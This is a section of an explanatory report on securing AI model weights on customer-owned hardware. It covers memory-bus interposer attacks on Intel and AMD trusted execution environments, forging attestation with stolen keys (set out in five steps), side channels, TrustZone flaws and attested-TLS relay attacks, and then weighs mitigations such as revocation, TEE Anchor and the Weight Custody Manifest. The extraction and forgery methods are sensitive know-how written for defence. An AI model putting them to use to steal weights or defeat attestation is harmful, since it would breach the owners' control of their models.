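KU Leuven gives the price of the Battering RAM interposer and reports that the attack leaves no trace. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the WireTap figures and reports that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes. Before these attacks, published estimates put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000.

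Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel (2025) considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its memory encryption and did not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Intel's later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), takes the same position on the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because AMD excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors to defend against Battering RAM. This mode detects altered memory but would not stop an attacker who only watches for repeated ciphertext.

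New software cannot solve the problem either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. Sakurai concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for better hardware is not realistic.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud provider's guarded data centre but offers little to a model owner whose customer has the machine. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A device owner already has that control, while an outsider would have to break into the system to get it.

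### One tapped device or a forged TEE

An attacker can use a memory tap in two ways. The more limited one is to read secrets from a genuine TEE while it runs the model.

A dictionary works poorly for reading the weights because the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which holds eight 16-bit weights. Even with only 1,000 plausible values per weight, a block would have 10²⁴ possible contents. But the attacker can instead try to steal the private key that the TEE uses to receive the model's decryption key. Chuang and colleagues stole such a private key from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to get the master key that all of the network's enclaves share. An attacker using Battering RAM on an affected SGX server could read the unencrypted weights directly.

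The other way is to steal the attestation key, which affects every model owner who accepts that processor. Normally the owner's server releases the decryption key once the hardware has signed a statement identifying the approved program. With the stolen key, the attacker can sign such a statement without running a TEE:

1. The attacker extracts the provisioning certification key, for which Intel has issued a certificate, from one machine.
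2. The attacker creates a new attestation key and signs it with the stolen one, as Intel's own software would.
3. An ordinary program contacts the model owner. It presents a statement with the measurement of the approved program and a public key that the attacker generated.
4. The owner's server finds valid signatures and the expected measurement, so it encrypts the model's decryption key for the attacker's public key.
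5. The attacker decrypts the model and copies the weights.

The attacker needs the interposer only for the first step. Afterwards, they can request later versions of the model, or other companies' models, from any computer. Obfuscation doesn't prevent this, because the fake TEE also receives a partition's masks and private slices.

WireTap demonstrated this kind of theft on Secret's test network, which accepted a forged attestation and sent back the secret seed from which its members derive their keys. The paper recommends that such networks stop accepting arbitrary machines. A company that sells a protected model to anyone with suitable hardware is in much the same position, since an attacker can buy a machine and become a customer.

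The forgery also works against GPU TEEs. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running the workload with no protection. They did not need to break the GPU, because the check did not establish that the GPU and the supposed TEE on the main processor were in the same machine.

AMD's attestation keys are harder to get by tapping memory because, unlike Intel's, they do not pass through it. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses only software to get them from one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan. The attack runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor, then reads the seed of the attestation key from the chip's fuses. A later firmware update cannot give the chip a new seed because the fuses are permanent.

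### What timing and memory addresses reveal

Side channels can leak information even when the attacker cannot read or forge a key. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed in 2020 that SGX encrypts the data on the memory bus but not the addresses. An observer can therefore see which parts of memory an enclave uses. The observer misses requests that the processor answers from its cache, because they never reach the bus.

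These addresses, like the memory sizes and job times that TZ-LLM leaves visible, may reveal a conventional LLM's structure but not the values of its weights. This matters mainly if the developer keeps the architecture secret, because the attacker already knows the structure of a model that comes from a public checkpoint. In a mixture-of-experts model, the addresses could also show which experts the model selects for each token.

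HyperTheft, an attack published in 2024, extracts a model's weights from patterns in the repeated ciphertext that deterministic encryption produces. AMD has since introduced a feature that hides ciphertext from the software managing a virtual machine, but an attacker can still capture it on the bus with an interposer.

Partitioned schemes can also leak secrets through the TEE's own corrections. In ShadowNet and ArrowCloak, the TEE puts the GPU's outputs back in their original order. If the program fetches output 17, then 3, then 940, its memory accesses follow the secret order. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 KB and usually stays in the cache, where a bus tap cannot detect accesses to it. But a cache attack can typically reveal which 64-byte unit the program accessed, and each unit holds 32 of these numbers. That would narrow each column's position from 4,096 possibilities to 32,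 and comparison with a public checkpoint could then identify the exact position. A developer can prevent this leak by making the program access every unit for every output, which slows the correction. The published timings do not include this step.

Huang and colleagues also list side channels as one way to steal a model from a phone. They say an attacker may use signals such as memory allocation, accelerator offloading and visible ciphertext.

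### TrustZone on phones

The three interposer attacks targeted servers with removable memory modules. A phone's memory is usually soldered close to the processor, which makes it harder to tap. But TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so an attacker who reaches the signals can read the data directly unless the phone has separate memory encryption.

Software flaws have been a more common way into TrustZone than physical attacks. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) examined the TrustZone program that protects cryptographic keys on Samsung's Galaxy S8 to S21 phones. The program encrypted each key before storing it outside the secure world, but it let the normal world choose a value that must never repeat. An attacker who controlled Android could reuse the value and recover the protected keys. Newer phones had a safer format, but the attacker could make them fall back to the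 old one. Samsung issued patches. A similar mistake would also expose a model's decryption key.

Physical attacks can also compromise the start-up code on which TrustZone depends. In December 2025 Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, reported an attack on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 phone chip. Its researchers disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses during start-up and ran their own code at the highest privilege level, which controls both the normal and the secure world. The start-up code they attacked is built into the chip, so an update cannot replace it. MediaTek, like Intel and AMD, considered such physical attacks out of scope for the product.

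These results concern particular programs and chips, so they don't show that every phone's owner can defeat its protections. A company can refuse to install a model on phones with known flaws, but it would still depend on phone makers to report those flaws and on customers to install the patches.

### Relaying an attestation from another machine

An attacker can sometimes misuse a genuine attestation without stealing any hardware key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections. The paper uses the verification tool ProVerif to formally analyse seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection during setup. It finds that all seven allow relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while connected to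 another.

In the simplest case, the client sends a random number, and the attacker passes it to a genuine TEE. The TEE signs a statement containing the number. The attacker returns the statement to the client, which then accepts the attacker's own connection as protected.

A customer who owns the device can easily relay the signed statement by running the approved program in the device's genuine TEE and placing an ordinary program between it and the model owner. If the signed statement contains only the random number, the model owner sends the decryption key straight to the ordinary program. In that case, relaying is a serious threat and requires no interposer.

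Relaying an attestation statement matters much less if the statement also contains a public key that the TEE generated, and the model's owner encrypts the model's key with it, because the attacker then gets only ciphertext. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) explains that a relay against this kind of binding works only if someone outside the TEE obtains the matching private key. A device owner could get it with a memory tap, but could then also decrypt the model's key without relaying anything. The private key might also leak through a programming error or poor random numbers.

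Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends sending secrets only after attestation is complete. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a system built this way, but Sardar and colleagues also urge developers to attest after the connection is established. One affected company, Privasys, made that change in September 2026. The systems of Meta and Edgeless Systems were still vulnerable at that time, according to the same analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to the application.

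Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field, partly because their CVE has a higher severity score than the known hardware attacks. That comparison is of little use for judging TEE.fail, which has no score because the manufacturers declined to treat it as a vulnerability. For a model on a customer's device, TEE.fail is worse than the attested TLS flaw, because a correct protocol can prevent relay attacks but cannot detect a stolen attestation key.

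### Revocation and approved machines

A model owner who learns that an attestation key has been stolen can stop accepting it. Manufacturers publish lists of revoked keys, but Sakurai warns that they may take time to add a stolen key and suggests that organizations keep their own lists. Revocation also depends on someone noticing the theft. The machine from which Chuang and colleagues took the key still had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. Revoking a key prevents the attacker from using it to obtain the next model, but the attacker still has any weights already obtained.

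Owners can also accept only machines they know. Every TEE processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to it, so a stolen key can impersonate only the chip it came from. In TEE Anchor, the organization that runs a machine signs a certificate for its chip identifier. The model owner then checks two things:

1. The ordinary attestation is valid.
2. The identifier in it matches one that the organization has certified and not withdrawn.

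The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines. An attacker who takes a key from a second-hand server fails the second check because nobody has certified that server.

TEE Anchor assumes that the attacker cannot physically access a certified machine. This is plausible for a bank that guards its servers and has no wish to steal the model, but a dishonest customer can attach an interposer to the certified machine itself. Certification therefore protects the model's owner only against outsiders and customers who substitute another machine.

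Model owners can also release less. Separate keys for each device prevent one customer from opening another's encrypted file, but if every file contains the same weights, one successful theft exposes the model. An owner can install a smaller model on devices and keep its best one on its servers. It can also keep some of a model's weights on its servers, as SLIP does, but the model then can't run offline. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to license the weights of its own MAI models to companies for adaptation but will let the models run only in its Azure cloud.

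### The Weight Custody Manifest and Microsoft's guidance

For models that do leave the owner's servers, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. It is an open format in which the model owner states the conditions for releasing the decryption key. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the usual attestation sequence, in which a key broker checks the evidence against the owner's conditions. The attestation includes a transport key for one launch of the protected program, and the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that launch can open it, which also addresses the simple relay.

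The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it does not test any of this on real hardware. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs. Passing them shows that the program's logic works, but not that a particular server is secure. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds.

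Even on real hardware, the broker cannot tell whether a valid signature comes from the chip or from someone who has stolen its key, as OPAQUE acknowledges. The owner can withdraw authorization later, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* treats keeping authorization current as part of the scheme. Withdrawal stops a compliant TEE but has no effect on a copy of the weights that has already leaked.

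On September 4, 2026, Microsoft published guidance on the same problem. *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) advises organizations to verify the systems, software and AI assets they rely on before they release models or credentials. That order is sound, but verification that relies on attestation depends on the attestation key staying secure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that offline operation can delay patches and oversight. A device that rarely connects can also keep using a model after the model's owner withdraws permission.

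The available measures differ widely in maturity:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with manufacturers' revocation lists | Deployed | Intel and AMD servers |
| AMD's provider-specific attestation keys | Available to registered cloud providers | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Released with Intel's attestation software | SGX and TDX |
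| TEE Anchor | Prototype | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP; Arm CCA in an emulator |
| TLSLatch | Research system | Tested on Hygon servers |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | CPU and GPU TEEs |
| Large-memory encryption that changes with every write | Open research problem | None |

Almost all of these measures are for servers. Arm CCA may eventually bring TEE Anchor's approach to phones, but Sakurai tested the Arm CCA part in an emulator because no production hardware was available.
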